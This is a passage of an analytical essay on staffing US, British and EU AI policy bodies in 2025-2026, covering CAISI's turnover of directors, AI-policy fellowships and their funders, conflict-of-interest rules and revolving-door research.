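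Sacks stepped down in March 2026 after about 14 months and became co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Krishnan announced in June that he would leave at the end of the month, without giving a reason, according to Reuters' *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). He had served for about 17 months. Ryan Baasch, deputy director of the National Economic Council, continued their work on overriding state AI laws. Thomas Lind, Cairncross's head of policy, was also planning to leave, and Axios called his departure a further loss of technical expertise.

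The White House did not name another czar until October. In July, PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* described the administration as having no clear lead on AI. The gap of about seven months included the export controls, the delay and later approval of an OpenAI model, and a dispute over whether to restrict Chinese models. Sacks kept his influence after leaving the job because it came more from his relationship with the president than from the office. This makes accountability harder, because Congress can at least ask an official to explain a decision, while an outside adviser the president listens to can shape it without answering to anyone.

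Jay Clayton, the second czar, leads a body Trump calls the Super Intelligence Force. Clayton once chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission and was later the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. He had been Director of National Intelligence only since August, and kept that job. The other leaders Trump named were Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and a former Uber executive; and Scott Kupor of OPM. All four have law degrees, according to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. Clayton also has an undergraduate degree in engineering, but none of the four has worked as an AI researcher.

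The Force has 120 days to report on the risks and opportunities of AI and on the government's role, so its report is due around the beginning of February 2027. It will also review how the government learns of breaches, hacks and other incidents, and recommend better responses under existing law. It reports to the president and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles, according to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*. Clayton therefore has excellent access and, as intelligence director, real authority over the spy agencies. His authority over AI companies is much weaker because Congress has passed no broad AI law for him to apply.

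Clayton's legal background may not matter much, because a czar mostly coordinates, and at the SEC he oversaw an industry that understood its own products better than its regulator did. It would matter if he had no technical staff close by. The plan to bring three CAISI officials into the White House could partly solve that problem. According to CNA, a White House official defended the plan by saying that coordination with the Commerce Department had gone badly, so CAISI's leaders should be closer to the decisions. Lutnick himself had invited Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, to help manage CAISI about six months earlier.

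Critics told the Associated Press that moving the testers closer could let the White House alter or mute CAISI's findings to suit the technology industry. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, thinks the choice of an intelligence chief and a Pentagon official turns model safety into a national security matter that the executive decides in secret. If he is right, the argument from accountability is much weaker, because voters cannot judge a decision that nobody explains to them. Others expect CAISI to gain prominence and perhaps money. Its regular budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

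### CAISI's directors

Gina Raimondo, President Biden's commerce secretary, named Elizabeth Kelly the first director of the U.S. AI Safety Institute in February 2024. Kelly had been a special assistant to the president on economic policy, according to FedScoop's *Raimondo announces picks for U.S. AI Safety Institute's director, CTO*. Under her, the institute reached agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to test their models before release. She left in February 2025, about two weeks after Trump took office (Insurance Journal, 2025).

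More than 14 months then passed before the Commerce Department brought in Collin Burns, and the centre seems to have had no permanent director in that time. CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, introduced the centre when NIST presented its AI work in March 2026.

Burns, an AI researcher, had worked at OpenAI and, since December 2024, at Anthropic. The Washington Post reported that he started on a Monday in April and that the White House forced him out that Thursday. Its anonymous sources said officials objected to his time at Anthropic, and one said some senior White House figures had not heard of the choice in advance. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, wrote that Burns had given up valuable Anthropic stock and moved across the country for the job. Ball called the removal "a dumb but predictable own goal", according to Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official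 After Just Four Days* (2026), which summarised the Post's story.

The Commerce Department's version is milder. Mitchell (2026) reports in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* that a department official thanked Burns for his willingness to serve and said the department had decided to move in a different direction. In her account, the department picked someone else while Burns was still onboarding. The two versions differ on who made the decision and whether Burns had begun the job, although a new employee in his first week could be both working and onboarding.

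The department gave no reason, so its statement does not contradict the Post's explanation. I find the Post's explanation more likely because Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, the defense secretary had declared the company a supply chain risk, and the two sides were in court. Still, it depends on unnamed sources. Representative Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, asked Lutnick in August for the specific justification and set a deadline of 1 September (Khanna 2026).

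Burns's removal is the clearest case of selection for loyalty in AI policy, though nobody seems to have accused him of personal disloyalty, and his previous employer was apparently reason enough. That criterion is harmful in this field because only a few companies build the most advanced models, and most people with direct experience of them have worked at one. If a White House rules out one of these companies for political reasons, it shrinks an already small pool of candidates, and researchers at the other companies will notice what happened to someone who gave up stock to serve.

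His replacement was Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Fall had also worked at the Office of Naval Research and in the White House science office, then spent nearly four years at MITRE, a non-profit research organisation, according to MeriTalk. He had long experience of managing science in government, but had not made his career in machine learning. He resigned in July after three months. A Commerce official told Axios that the appointment "was always intended to be temporary", but the department had announced him in April as the next director without calling the job temporary. Khanna's letter cites public reports that the White House ousted Fall too, while Commerce describes his departure as a resignation.

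Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then also became acting head of CAISI. In July the department expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but it had not done so by early November. In the 21 months between Kelly's departure and November, the centre appears to have had a permanent director for little more than Fall's three months.

| Person | Post | Background | Appointment | Time in post |
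|---|---|---|---|---|
| David Sacks | White House AI czar | Venture capital | President's choice; special government employee | About 14 months, to March 2026 |
| Sriram Krishnan | White House senior AI adviser | Venture capital | White House staff | About 17 months, to June 2026 |
| Jay Clayton | White House AI czar | Law, financial regulation | President's choice; Senate-confirmed for his intelligence post | Since October 2026 |
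| Elizabeth Kelly | CAISI director | White House economic policy | Commerce secretary's choice | 12 months, to February 2025 |
| Collin Burns | CAISI director | AI research at OpenAI and Anthropic | Commerce Department's choice | 4 days, April 2026 |
| Chris Fall | CAISI director | Managing government science | Commerce Department's choice; "temporary" in its later account | 3 months, to July 2026 |
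| Arvind Raman | Acting CAISI director | University engineering dean | Senate-confirmed as NIST director | Since July 2026 |

Congress has never written CAISI into law, so no statute governs its director's selection, term or removal. It is uncertain which legal category of appointment Kelly, Burns and Fall held. None of them needed Senate approval, and in practice political leaders could remove all three at will. Only Raman has a clear status, and it comes from his main job. Even if Burns had held a career or term post, he would have had little protection in his first week, because new federal employees serve a probation period.

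Raimondo named Paul Christiano the centre's head of AI safety in April 2024. He had led OpenAI's work on alignment, the effort to make models behave as their developers intend. VentureBeat, which described the position as non-political, cited two anonymous sources who said some NIST staff had threatened to resign over his expected appointment. Unlike Kelly and Burns, he was still there in July 2026, having stayed through a change of president and a long vacancy above him. But without a settled director, a technical head has nobody to carry his findings to the people who make decisions.

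The Vacancies Act limits temporary service in Senate-confirmed posts to keep presidents from relying on acting officials indefinitely. The basic limit is 210 days, with extra time at the start of a presidency and while a nomination is pending. The Act covers the NIST director but not CAISI's director, who isn't Senate-confirmed, so it doesn't force the White House to fill the CAISI post.

### Advisers without command in Britain and Brussels

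Britain gives its political leaders AI advice without giving the advisers much power. The Prime Minister's Adviser on AI runs no department and has no statutory powers. Jade Leung, who had worked at OpenAI, held the post until the end of September 2026 while also serving as AISI's chief technology officer. This arrangement directly addressed the American problem, because the person who oversaw model testing also advised the prime minister, but it depended heavily on one person. When Leung stepped back because of personal circumstances, both full-time jobs became vacant at once, and the government said only that it would appoint a new adviser "in due course" (Cabinet Office, *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute*, 2026). She stayed on as AISI's vice-chair and as security adviser to the government's AI taskforce. The adviser post had already changed hands in 2025,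 when Matt Clifford, a technology investor, left after about half a year.

AISI also has a chair from outside the civil service, the entrepreneur and investor Ian Hogarth. He led the taskforce that became AISI, with direct access to the prime minister. Such a chair speaks for the institute in public and gives it access to ministers, while a director manages the staff. Since September 2025 the interim director has been a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency. The British institute has also gone a long time without a permanent director, but its interim director came from inside government and took over an organisation with more than three times CAISI's staff.

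British special advisers are the closest equivalent to American Schedule C aides. They can tell officials what the minister wants and comment on drafts, but their code of conduct bars them from managing permanent civil servants, authorising spending or using the minister's legal powers. A minister who wants an AI model withdrawn would have to act personally under whatever law applies, with career officials preparing the decision. This process is slower than what happened in Washington in June, and it leaves a clearer record of who decided what.

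In Brussels, members of a commissioner's private office speak for the commissioner and settle disputes with other private offices before the 27 commissioners meet. They can press the AI Office to hurry or to drop an idea, but they do not run it. The accountability argument is weaker here than in either national system, because voters do not elect commissioners. National governments nominate them, and the European Parliament approves the whole Commission in a single vote.

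### What the performance studies measured

The best-known comparison of appointees and career managers is David Lewis's *Testing Pendleton's Premise* (2007), which uses the George W. Bush administration's grades for its own programmes. The White House budget office scored each programme out of 100 on its purpose and design, planning, management and results, with results counting for half. Lewis matched the scores to the officials in charge of the bureaus that ran the programmes and compared appointees with career managers, adjusting for the type of programme, the size and structure of the agency and the political leaning of the policy.

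Programmes run by appointees scored about five points lower on a 100-point scale than those run by career managers. Looking for an explanation, Lewis found that appointees had more formal education on average and more experience managing in business and non-profit organisations, but that neither was linked to better scores. Previous work in the bureau and longer time in the job were associated with higher scores, and career managers had more of both.

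Gallo and Lewis (2012), in *The Consequences of Presidential Patronage for Federal Agency Performance*, used the same grades to compare appointees by how they got their jobs. Programmes run by people from the president's campaign or party scored lower than those run by other appointees or by career managers. This suggests that appointees differ too much to be treated as one group, and that choosing them for their knowledge harms programme performance less than choosing them to reward their support.

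Budget officials working for a Republican president assigned the grades, and they may have been harder on programmes that Democrats favoured. Lewis's adjustment for policy content partly corrects for this. Any bias towards the president's own appointees would have raised their scores, so the real gap may be larger than the one he measured. A more serious problem is that managers were not assigned at random. Presidents may put appointees in charge of bureaus that are already troubled or controversial, and no statistical adjustment can fully correct for that. Both studies also cover a single administration.

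Later research with stronger designs supports part of the finding. Guo Xu, in *The Costs of Patronage* (2018), studied governors of British colonies from 1854 to 1966. While the minister in London controlled appointments, governors with personal connections to him got better-paid colonies, where they raised less revenue and invested less. The gap disappeared after Britain abolished patronage in these posts, which makes differences between the colonies a less likely explanation.

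Guillermo Toral's *The Benefits of Patronage* (2024), a study of local government in Brazil, found more mixed results. Political connections can make officials more effective by bringing them resources and trust and by letting politicians monitor them closely. The study is the best evidence I know of for the access argument, although running municipal services in Brazil is very different from regulating AI companies.

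### Do the results apply to testing AI models?

CAISI's directors have lacked the two traits Lewis found useful, experience in the bureau and time in the job. Kelly could not have had prior experience there because the institute was new, and she stayed a year. Fall had the kind of government management record that seems to help in general, but three months is too short for it to show. Burns probably knew more about frontier models than any other director, but Lewis's results don't show whether such knowledge helps, because the budget office was grading things like loan schemes and grant programmes.

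Its scoring would also miss much of what matters at a testing centre. A programme did well if it had clear goals and could show progress towards them, whereas CAISI succeeds if it spots a dangerous AI ability early and the right people believe it. A centre with a poorly connected career director might write excellent reports that nobody reads and still earn a high grade.

Krause, Lewis and Douglas come closer to technical work in *Political Appointments, Civil Service Systems, and Bureaucratic Competence* (2006), which compared how accurately American state governments forecast their tax revenue. Forecasts were better in states that chose the agency head and staff by different methods, for example a politically appointed head and staff hired on merit, than in states that used one method for both. They attribute this to each group checking the other.

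On paper CAISI has this mixture, since the political leadership chooses a director who sits above specialists such as Christiano. AISI has a version of it too, with an outside chair, an adviser close to the prime minister and technical staff hired on skill. By this reasoning, the post of CAISI director standing empty or changing hands too fast for the director to learn the work and vouch for the staff is a bigger problem in the United States than a politician filling it. Revenue forecasters, however, have one advantage over people who test AI models, because they find out at the end of each year whether they were right.

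## Do fellowships and hires from industry bring expertise or influence?

A government has to rely heavily on the judgement of people who test AI models, because they seldom find out whether their warnings were right. Many of them come from outside government, and a charity may be paying their salary or an AI company may still owe them shares. They can bring knowledge that the civil service lacks, along with the priorities of whoever paid them.

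### From application to desk

A placement fellowship puts an expert in a government or legislative office for a limited time, and a charity or learned society often pays for it. The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington non-profit, runs the best-known American one for AI. Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026) gives the timetable for the 2027 round. Applications closed on 30 August 2026. Horizon interviews candidates, checks their references and sets a short paid work test. It planned to make most offers by the end of November. From January to March, the new fellows train part-time and remotely in how the federal government works and in writing policy memos. In April and May they approach the offices they want to join, with introductions and interview practice from Horizon, and most get several offers. They usually start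 in the summer, about ten months after applying, which is roughly three times as long as the average federal hire takes.

Horizon pays the salary, which is $130,000 for an ordinary fellow and at least $190,000 for a senior one, plus $17,000 in place of benefits. The host office directs and supervises all the fellow's work. The placement lasts a year and can be renewed once. Junior fellows have a base salary of $78,000 a year, serve for six months and can go only to think tanks.

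Fellows' work depends on their host. In Congress they can brief members, prepare hearings and help draft bills. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, directly supported the scheme's first class of 15. According to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Senior Program Associate, Accelerator Fellowship*, more than 80 fellows have taken up placements since 2022, and Horizon was training and placing another 35 in 2026. Those totals include placements at think tanks, so the number who had worked in government is lower.

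TechCongress places technologists only in Congress. Its 2026 class, the sixteenth, has 15 people, according to TechCongress' *Where They're Serving*. They advise on subjects including AI, data privacy, export controls and energy. TechCongress' *January 2026 Congressional Innovation Fellows* lists a former technology consultant in the office of Julie Fedorchak, a North Dakota Republican, and, in the office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a New York Democrat, a company founder who had worked on New York's AI legislation.

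The American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) has run the oldest of these schemes since 1973. It takes experienced engineers and scientists with doctorates for a year, which many extend to two. AAAS's *2025 STPF fellowship template media release* (2026) lists 148 fellows for 2025-26, including 102 in the executive branch and 38 in Congress, six of whom form a special AI group. AI is a small part of the AAAS programme but the main focus of Horizon's.

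A loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act works differently, because the expert already has an employer, such as a university. The agency and the university agree on how to split the salary, and the agency can pay all, some or none of it. The borrowed professor can stay on the university's payroll or take a temporary federal appointment. Either way, the professor does the agency's work under its supervision and can hold authority there. The National Science Foundation has long used such loans to bring in people to run whole grant divisions.

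Over 90 per cent of Horizon's alumni have moved into full-time roles "in policy and government", according to Binghamton University. Founders Pledge, a charity adviser, puts the share in policy and public service at 100 per cent in an undated page, *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. Both figures include think tanks, and neither shows how many alumni stay in government. AAAS reports that 76 per cent of its alumni continued to advocate for specific policies, which a university professor can do as easily as an official. These figures show that fellowships are good at recruiting people to policy work, but how much expertise the government itself keeps is much less certain.

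### European counterparts

Seconded national experts are the closest equivalent in Brussels to staff on loan to the US government. Their home employers keep paying them, and the European Commission normally adds a living allowance. They must have worked for their home employer for at least a year, must act solely in the Commission's interest during the secondment, and generally cannot represent the Commission alone. Even so, a country with a large AI company might want a sympathetic official in the AI Office, much as a foundation might want one in the Senate.

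Britain pays for most of its own fellows. Since 2021, Downing Street's data science team has run Innovation Fellowships, which bring engineers and data scientists into government on fixed-term contracts, usually for a year at first. In July 2025 the government also announced a fellowship for engineers who would build open-source AI tools for departments, funded by $1 million from Meta and paid through the Alan Turing Institute, the national centre for AI research. Meta develops AI models, so it has a more direct commercial interest than any charity. But the fellows it funds write software for public services and do not advise on how to regulate Meta, which makes the arrangement easier to defend.

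### Who paid for the fellows

In October 2023 Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving according to ABC Color's *Qué es el altruismo eficaz, su nexo con la IA* (2026), gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. It is close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good per dollar and gives high priority to the risk of an AI catastrophe. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, who were leading the Senate's AI work with the majority leader, each had a Horizon fellow working on AI or biosecurity. Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing licences for advanced AI, had a Horizon fellow who came straight from OpenAI.

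The critics Politico quoted made two separate complaints. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, and Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, thought the fellows would turn Congress's attention towards speculative disasters and away from bias, misinformation and lost privacy. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, objected to the funding, whatever the fellows believed. He called it a conflict of interest for them to work on issues in which their funder has a stake. Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017 and had a senior staff member on Anthropic's board.

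Remco Zwetsloot, Horizon's director, replied that the fellowship pursues no policy goals, does not screen applicants for their views on long-term AI risk and does not steer fellows to particular offices. Mike Levine, Open Philanthropy's spokesman, said its funders were not seeking profit, and Moskovitz promised to put any return on Anthropic back into philanthropy. Levine also argued that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies most. Raji expected the opposite, because only a few companies could afford to comply. The companies themselves disagreed about licensing, which OpenAI's chief executive had called for and an Anthropic co-founder had opposed.

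The denial about screening is less convincing for the first class of fellows than for later ones. In an August 2022 document found by Politico, Open Philanthropy said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared its interest in global catastrophic risks, though it also valued "ideological diversity" and required no particular worldview. Horizon was also not fully independent financially. Zwetsloot would not tell Politico how much of its funding still came from Open Philanthropy. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* later reported that Good Ventures, the couple's foundation, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023.

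Politico took many of the placements from Horizon's own website, so Lazzaro (2023), retelling the story for Fortune, went too far in saying that the funder was "covertly wielding influence". David Skaggs, a former congressman who had chaired the House's outside ethics office, made the better point that routing the money through Horizon hid where the fellows came from. He thought the office hosting a fellow and the public should know the original donor.

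Neither report shows that a fellow changed a law. Politico reported that at least two fellows attended a closed Senate meeting on AI, which is evidence of access. The senators' offices said the fellows worked under senior staff and the senators made the decisions. The Examiner looked at a specific bill, Senator Jim Banks's GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have given American buyers priority over foreign ones for the most advanced chips. Banks, an Indiana Republican, had hosted a Horizon fellow, but his office did not answer when the Examiner asked whether the fellow had worked on the bill. Congress left the act out of the final defence bill that December. The Examiner counted nine fellows in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones, so if Horizon has an agenda, it has not pursued it through only one party.

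In 2023 the critics feared that fellows would help the leading AI companies, but two years later the Examiner stressed their work on export controls, which cost American chipmakers sales. A shared belief that advanced AI is dangerous fits both complaints better than simple corporate capture does. Such a belief is harder to regulate than a financial interest because conflict-of-interest laws deal with money, and it would make little sense for an office to reject AI experts for having opinions on AI.

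Much of the influence seems to come from the scarcity of expertise. If only one person in a Senate office understands how a model works, that person's view of which risks matter will strongly influence the office. Zwetsloot said that permanent in-house experts would be better, partly to keep corporate lobbyists from overpowering the government, and that he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. Adding fellows with different funders would reduce any one funder's influence, and hiring permanent staff would reduce it more.

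### Executive-branch placements since 2025

AAAS's *Program History* lists 281 fellows in 2024-25 and 148 the next year. Delays in security clearances, which AAAS says affect class size in the first months, may explain part of the fall but are unlikely to explain a drop of nearly half. Host agencies generally pay for their AAAS fellows, so cuts to agency budgets and staff quickly affect the programme. Congressional fellows are better protected because learned societies and foundations fund them.

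The government's own entry scheme for graduates, the Presidential Management Fellows programme, did worse. By the time the administration ended it in early 2025, it had also told agencies to lay off nearly all staff on probation. Fellows serve two years of probation, so the order covered recent classes too, according to Fortune's *Young people say they feel crushed* (2025). They had passed tests and a blind interview, which in some years only 3 per cent of applicants did.

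By mid-2026 the executive branch was looking for AI experts again. A presidential order that summer directed OPM to expand cybersecurity hiring through Tech Force, and a national security memorandum directed it to create a reserve of vetted outside AI experts whom agencies could call on, according to the Horizon Institute for Public Service's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?* Horizon also opened a second fellowship, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, for executive offices only. Horizon dropped the months of training for this fellowship and looked for people who could be useful on the first day, preferably with a security clearance. Fellows earn $170,000 to more than $200,000, and senior fellows earn $250,000 or more, according to the call that Ogar (2026) posted in *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)*. A senior fellow can therefore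 earn more than the ordinary federal pay scale allows.

The politics have become much worse for Horizon's original funder. In September 2026 a White House memo attacked effective altruism as "globalist" and sectarian, and official Defense Department accounts posted slogans against it, ABC Color reports. AFP's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026) adds that the memo accused the movement of putting shrimp before families. It is unclear whether any agency has turned away a fellow for this reason. Horizon says its donors span the political spectrum, but an appointee who has read the memo may judge it by its first donor alone.

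### Staff on leave from AI companies

Companies cannot lend staff to the government under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, so Tech Force created another way for their employees to serve. Its partners include Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, OpenAI, Palantir and xAI. They can provide training and mentors, nominate employees, and promise to consider Tech Force alumni for jobs. The programme expected to draw its experienced engineering managers largely from these companies, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

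Employees nominated by a company must take unpaid leave or resign, and then become full-time federal employees on a federal salary. Stock awards complicate the move, because engineers at technology companies often receive much of their pay as shares that become theirs over several years. The programme expects participants to keep these awards, but the companies have to check each case, and the agency's ethics office may have to do the same whenever a new project begins. This uncertainty is most likely to deter senior managers, who have the most to lose and whom the teams need as leaders.

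People on unpaid leave also remain legally tied to their employers. An engineer on leave from Microsoft still has a job there to return to, and federal law bars them from working on any government matter that would directly affect Microsoft's finances. This restriction is manageable for someone modernising a benefits system, but an evaluator on leave from OpenAI could not test OpenAI's models. Testing a rival's models would raise nearly the same problem, since a bad result for one company can help another.

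### Recusal, waivers and later jobs

The main US conflict-of-interest rule is section 208 of the federal criminal code. It bars executive-branch officials from taking part in a "particular matter" that will affect their own finances, or those of a spouse, a minor child, an employer or a company with which they are negotiating for a job. A contract, a licence or a test of one company's model is a particular matter. So is a rule aimed at one industry, but a policy for the whole economy is not. Officials can comply by staying out of the matter (recusal) or by selling the asset. Full-time officials who sell can usually postpone the capital gains tax, but special government employees cannot.

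Small holdings in listed companies are exempt from the federal conflict-of-interest law, with the lowest limit, $15,000, applying to matters that involve specific companies. The exemption does not cover shares in private companies, which are what most AI start-up employees hold. A separate ethics rule normally bars new officials for one year from matters in which a recent employer is a party. President Biden required his appointees to sign a pledge that extended this to two years, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office.

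People on loan under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act count as federal employees for section 208. Their home institution's financial interests therefore count as their own, but those of the institution's donors do not. A Horizon fellow on such a loan would have to stay out of a matter affecting Horizon but could still work on one affecting a company in which Horizon's largest donor had invested. Section 208 does not cover congressional staff or fellows, and the House and Senate apply their own ethics rules. Politico and the Examiner both say the Intergovernmental Personnel Act is the basis for paying fellows on Capitol Hill, but the legal definition of the agencies it covers lists bodies such as the Library of Congress and does not mention members' offices. Current law therefore mostly permits what Stretton objects to.

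The official who made an appointment can waive section 208 after finding in writing that the appointee's interest is "not so substantial as to be deemed likely to affect the integrity" of their work. A separate waiver for advisory committee members lets the government weigh its need for the expert against the conflict.

Former officials can never represent anyone before the government on a specific case they worked on personally. Senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. Because these rules restrict only contact with the government, a CAISI evaluator could join Anthropic the week after leaving and advise its staff on how the tests work.

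Britain relies on codes of conduct where the United States uses a criminal statute. Civil servants must declare relevant interests, and managers decide whether they should sell them or step aside. When Ian Hogarth became chair of the taskforce that grew into AISI, he agreed to sell his personal stakes in companies building large AI models. Senior officials need approval for new jobs for up to two years after leaving, and the government can ask them to delay starting or not to lobby. The Civil Service Commission took over the most senior officials' cases in October 2025, when the government closed the committee that had handled them. The rules have little legal force, so they depend on people caring about their reputations.

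The EU's Staff Regulations come closer to controlling which jobs officials take after they leave. For two years, former officials must tell their institution about any new job, and it can forbid the job or set conditions if the work is related to what they did in their last three years of service. Senior officials normally may not lobby former colleagues for 12 months after leaving. While in office, officials must also report any personal interest in a matter they handle. Similar duties apply to contract staff. Forbidding a new job would be hard on AI Office specialists, whose contracts have a maximum length and who have few possible employers in their field.

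### David Sacks's waivers

Sacks kept his ties to Craft Ventures, the investment firm he had co-founded. In March 2025 the White House counsel signed a waiver that let him work on cryptocurrency policy. According to the waiver, Sacks and the firm had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related holdings, at least $85 million of it his own. The counsel judged the remainder too small a share of his wealth to affect his work. A second waiver, later that year, covered AI. According to that waiver, he had sold or was selling stakes in large AI companies.

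In November 2025, The New York Times counted 708 remaining technology investments in Sacks's disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. The filings listed many of these as software or hardware companies, although they advertised themselves as AI businesses. The filings did not give the value of the stakes, so an outsider could not check whether they were insubstantial. Sacks's spokeswoman said he had followed the rules and that serving had cost him money.

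Both sides may be right. A waiver makes participation lawful, and selling $85 million of assets is a real sacrifice. But the waiver test compares each interest with the official's total wealth, so a stake that would disqualify an engineer may count as minor for a rich investor. In the White House, the person who applies the test works for the president who chose the adviser. An independent office could sign the waiver and publish the value of each stake.

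Collin Burns, whom the White House forced out of CAISI, had reportedly given up his Anthropic stock before he started. Federal law dealt with his remaining conflict by requiring him to stay out of matters involving Anthropic for a year. That would have been awkward for the head of a centre that tests Anthropic's models, but a deputy could have handled those matters. Sacks kept hundreds of investments and still stayed in his job for 14 months. In both cases, the White House's trust in the person mattered more than the formal conflict-of-interest rules.

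### Capture or schooling?

Economists have two main explanations for the revolving door, the movement of people between government and the companies it oversees. Under "capture", officials go easy on companies that might hire them. Under "schooling", companies hire former officials for what they have learned about complicated rules, which gives officials a reason to work hard and become known as experts. However, officials who will later sell their knowledge of the rules may prefer the rules to be complicated.

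Lucca, Seru and Trebbi (2014), in *The Revolving Door and Worker Flows in Banking Regulation*, used public CVs to trace the careers of about 35,000 current and former American bank regulators. They compared moves into and out of the agencies with the number of enforcement actions in each state. More regulators left for the private sector when enforcement was intense, the reverse of what one would expect if banks were rewarding leniency. They therefore favoured the "schooling" explanation, in which banks hire regulators for expertise gained on the job. However, their data cover flows of people and could easily miss an individual examiner who did a favour for a future employer.

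*The Revolving Door for Financial Regulators* (Shive and Forster, 2017) examines American financial companies that hired people from their own regulators. Measures of a company's risk fell in the quarters after such a hire, and Shive and Forster found little sign that hiring brought favourable treatment. This also fits the schooling explanation, in which companies hire former regulators for their knowledge, although a company that has already decided to be more careful may hire a former regulator for that reason. Share prices rose when companies announced these hires, but investors would welcome either expertise or connections, so the rise does little to show which the companies gained.

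DeHaan, Kedia, Koh and Rajgopal (2015) found that Securities and Exchange Commission lawyers who later joined firms defending clients against the Commission had generally been tougher in their cases. There were some signs of the opposite among lawyers based in Washington.

The strongest evidence for capture comes from patents. Tabakovic and Wollmann (2018), in *From Revolving Doors to Regulatory Capture?*, matched individual patent examiners to their decisions and to the law firms that later hired them. Examiners granted patents roughly 13 to 18 per cent more often to applicants represented by their future employers. They were also more lenient to other law firms where they were likely to look for work, and most lenient in years when firms were hiring. Later inventors cited these patents less than others, which suggests that the examiners were not just recognising good applications from firms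 they knew well.

The patent study is the most relevant to a regulator like the AI Office, where a small team judges one company's compliance and outsiders can't easily check the result. Bank supervision also has a long history of rules that newcomers must learn, so schooling can add a lot to their expertise, but AI has few binding rules so far. An evaluator today can offer an AI company mostly technical skill, which the company could have hired them for before they entered government, and inside knowledge of how the government tests.

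AI evaluators face a stronger temptation than patent examiners to favour a future employer, because a handful of companies can offer them many times a public salary. Fixed-term posts add to the temptation, since people in them know when they will need another job. But a lenient evaluator at CAISI or AISI can do less for a company than a lenient patent examiner can, because neither centre can license or block a model. Several people also usually work on each test, and a company that wants skilled staff has reason to hire whoever found the worst flaw in its product. The AI Office can impose fines, so the risk is greater there.

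All these studies follow people from government into industry. They provide little evidence about the moves that Tech Force and the fellowships depend on, from industry or a charity into government and perhaps back again. No comparable study of AI evaluators exists, and one would be hard to do because the patent study relied on thousands of examiners each making many decisions, while a testing centre examines a few dozen models. Section 208 applies only once an official starts negotiating for a job, but the patent examiners were lenient towards firms that might hire them. This suggests that an agency should ask its evaluators where they hope to work next before it assigns them a model.

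## Which system keeps its AI experts?

Governments lose AI experts through ordinary turnover and after elections. Under any government, companies offer more money, contracts run out and officials move to other jobs. After an election, new leaders may also dismiss people, shut them out of decisions or close their programmes. Better pay and longer contracts help with ordinary turnover but don't protect someone whose office a new government closes.

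Two large studies measured how well the American career civil service kept its staff through changes of president before 2025.

### American career officials after an election

*Elections, Ideology, and Turnover in the U.S. Federal Government* (Bolton, de Figueiredo and Lewis, 2016) uses the personnel records of 3.5 million federal employees from 1988 to 2011. It leaves out political appointees, and the data do not cover the Defense Department or the intelligence agencies. The paper estimates how much more likely people were to leave in a president's first year, and in agencies whose mission clashed with the president's politics. A clash meant a liberal agency under a Republican president or a conservative one under a Democrat, based on a survey in which experts rated the agencies. The estimates control for age, education, occupation, agency, length of service and local unemployment.

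| Career staff | Usual share leaving each year | Change in a president's first year | Extra departures per year in a mismatched agency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Senior executives | 8.0% | +1.6 points | +0.5 points |
| Supervisors | 5.5% | +0.2 points | +0.3 points |
| Grades 13 to 15 | 4.4% | Slightly lower | +0.1 points |
| All employees | 6.2% | Slightly lower | +0.4 points |

Only senior executives responded strongly. Their departure rate rose from 7.7 per cent in other years to 9.3 per cent in a president's first year, or about 110 more departures among 7,000 executives. Bolton and colleagues think this is because executives work closely with appointees and so have the most influence to lose. People in grades 13 to 15, the top of the ordinary pay scale, were a little more likely to stay, perhaps because they hoped for the jobs their superiors were leaving.

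The study's best-known figure, a 30.9 per cent increase in departures, describes the worst case, in which about 26 of every 100 senior executives left over three years instead of 20. About 19.8 per cent would normally leave an agency that matched the president's politics and ranked high among his priorities. The figure rose to 21.2 per cent if one of the three years followed a change of president. It reached 24 per cent in a mismatched agency, and 25.9 per cent if the president also took little interest in the agency's work. The effect of a mismatch faded after the third year and reversed for executives in a president's second term.

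An AI testing centre would not fit this worst case well, because recent presidents have taken a lot of interest in AI. Employees were less likely to leave agencies whose subjects featured in the State of the Union address.

### Do officials of the losing party leave?

Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2021), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, matched federal personnel records from 1997 to 2019 with voter registration lists to identify officials as Democrats, Republicans or neither. They could match only about 45 per cent of 2.8 million employees. The lists showed affiliation at one point, in spring 2020, and in fifteen states the company that supplied them had to estimate it.

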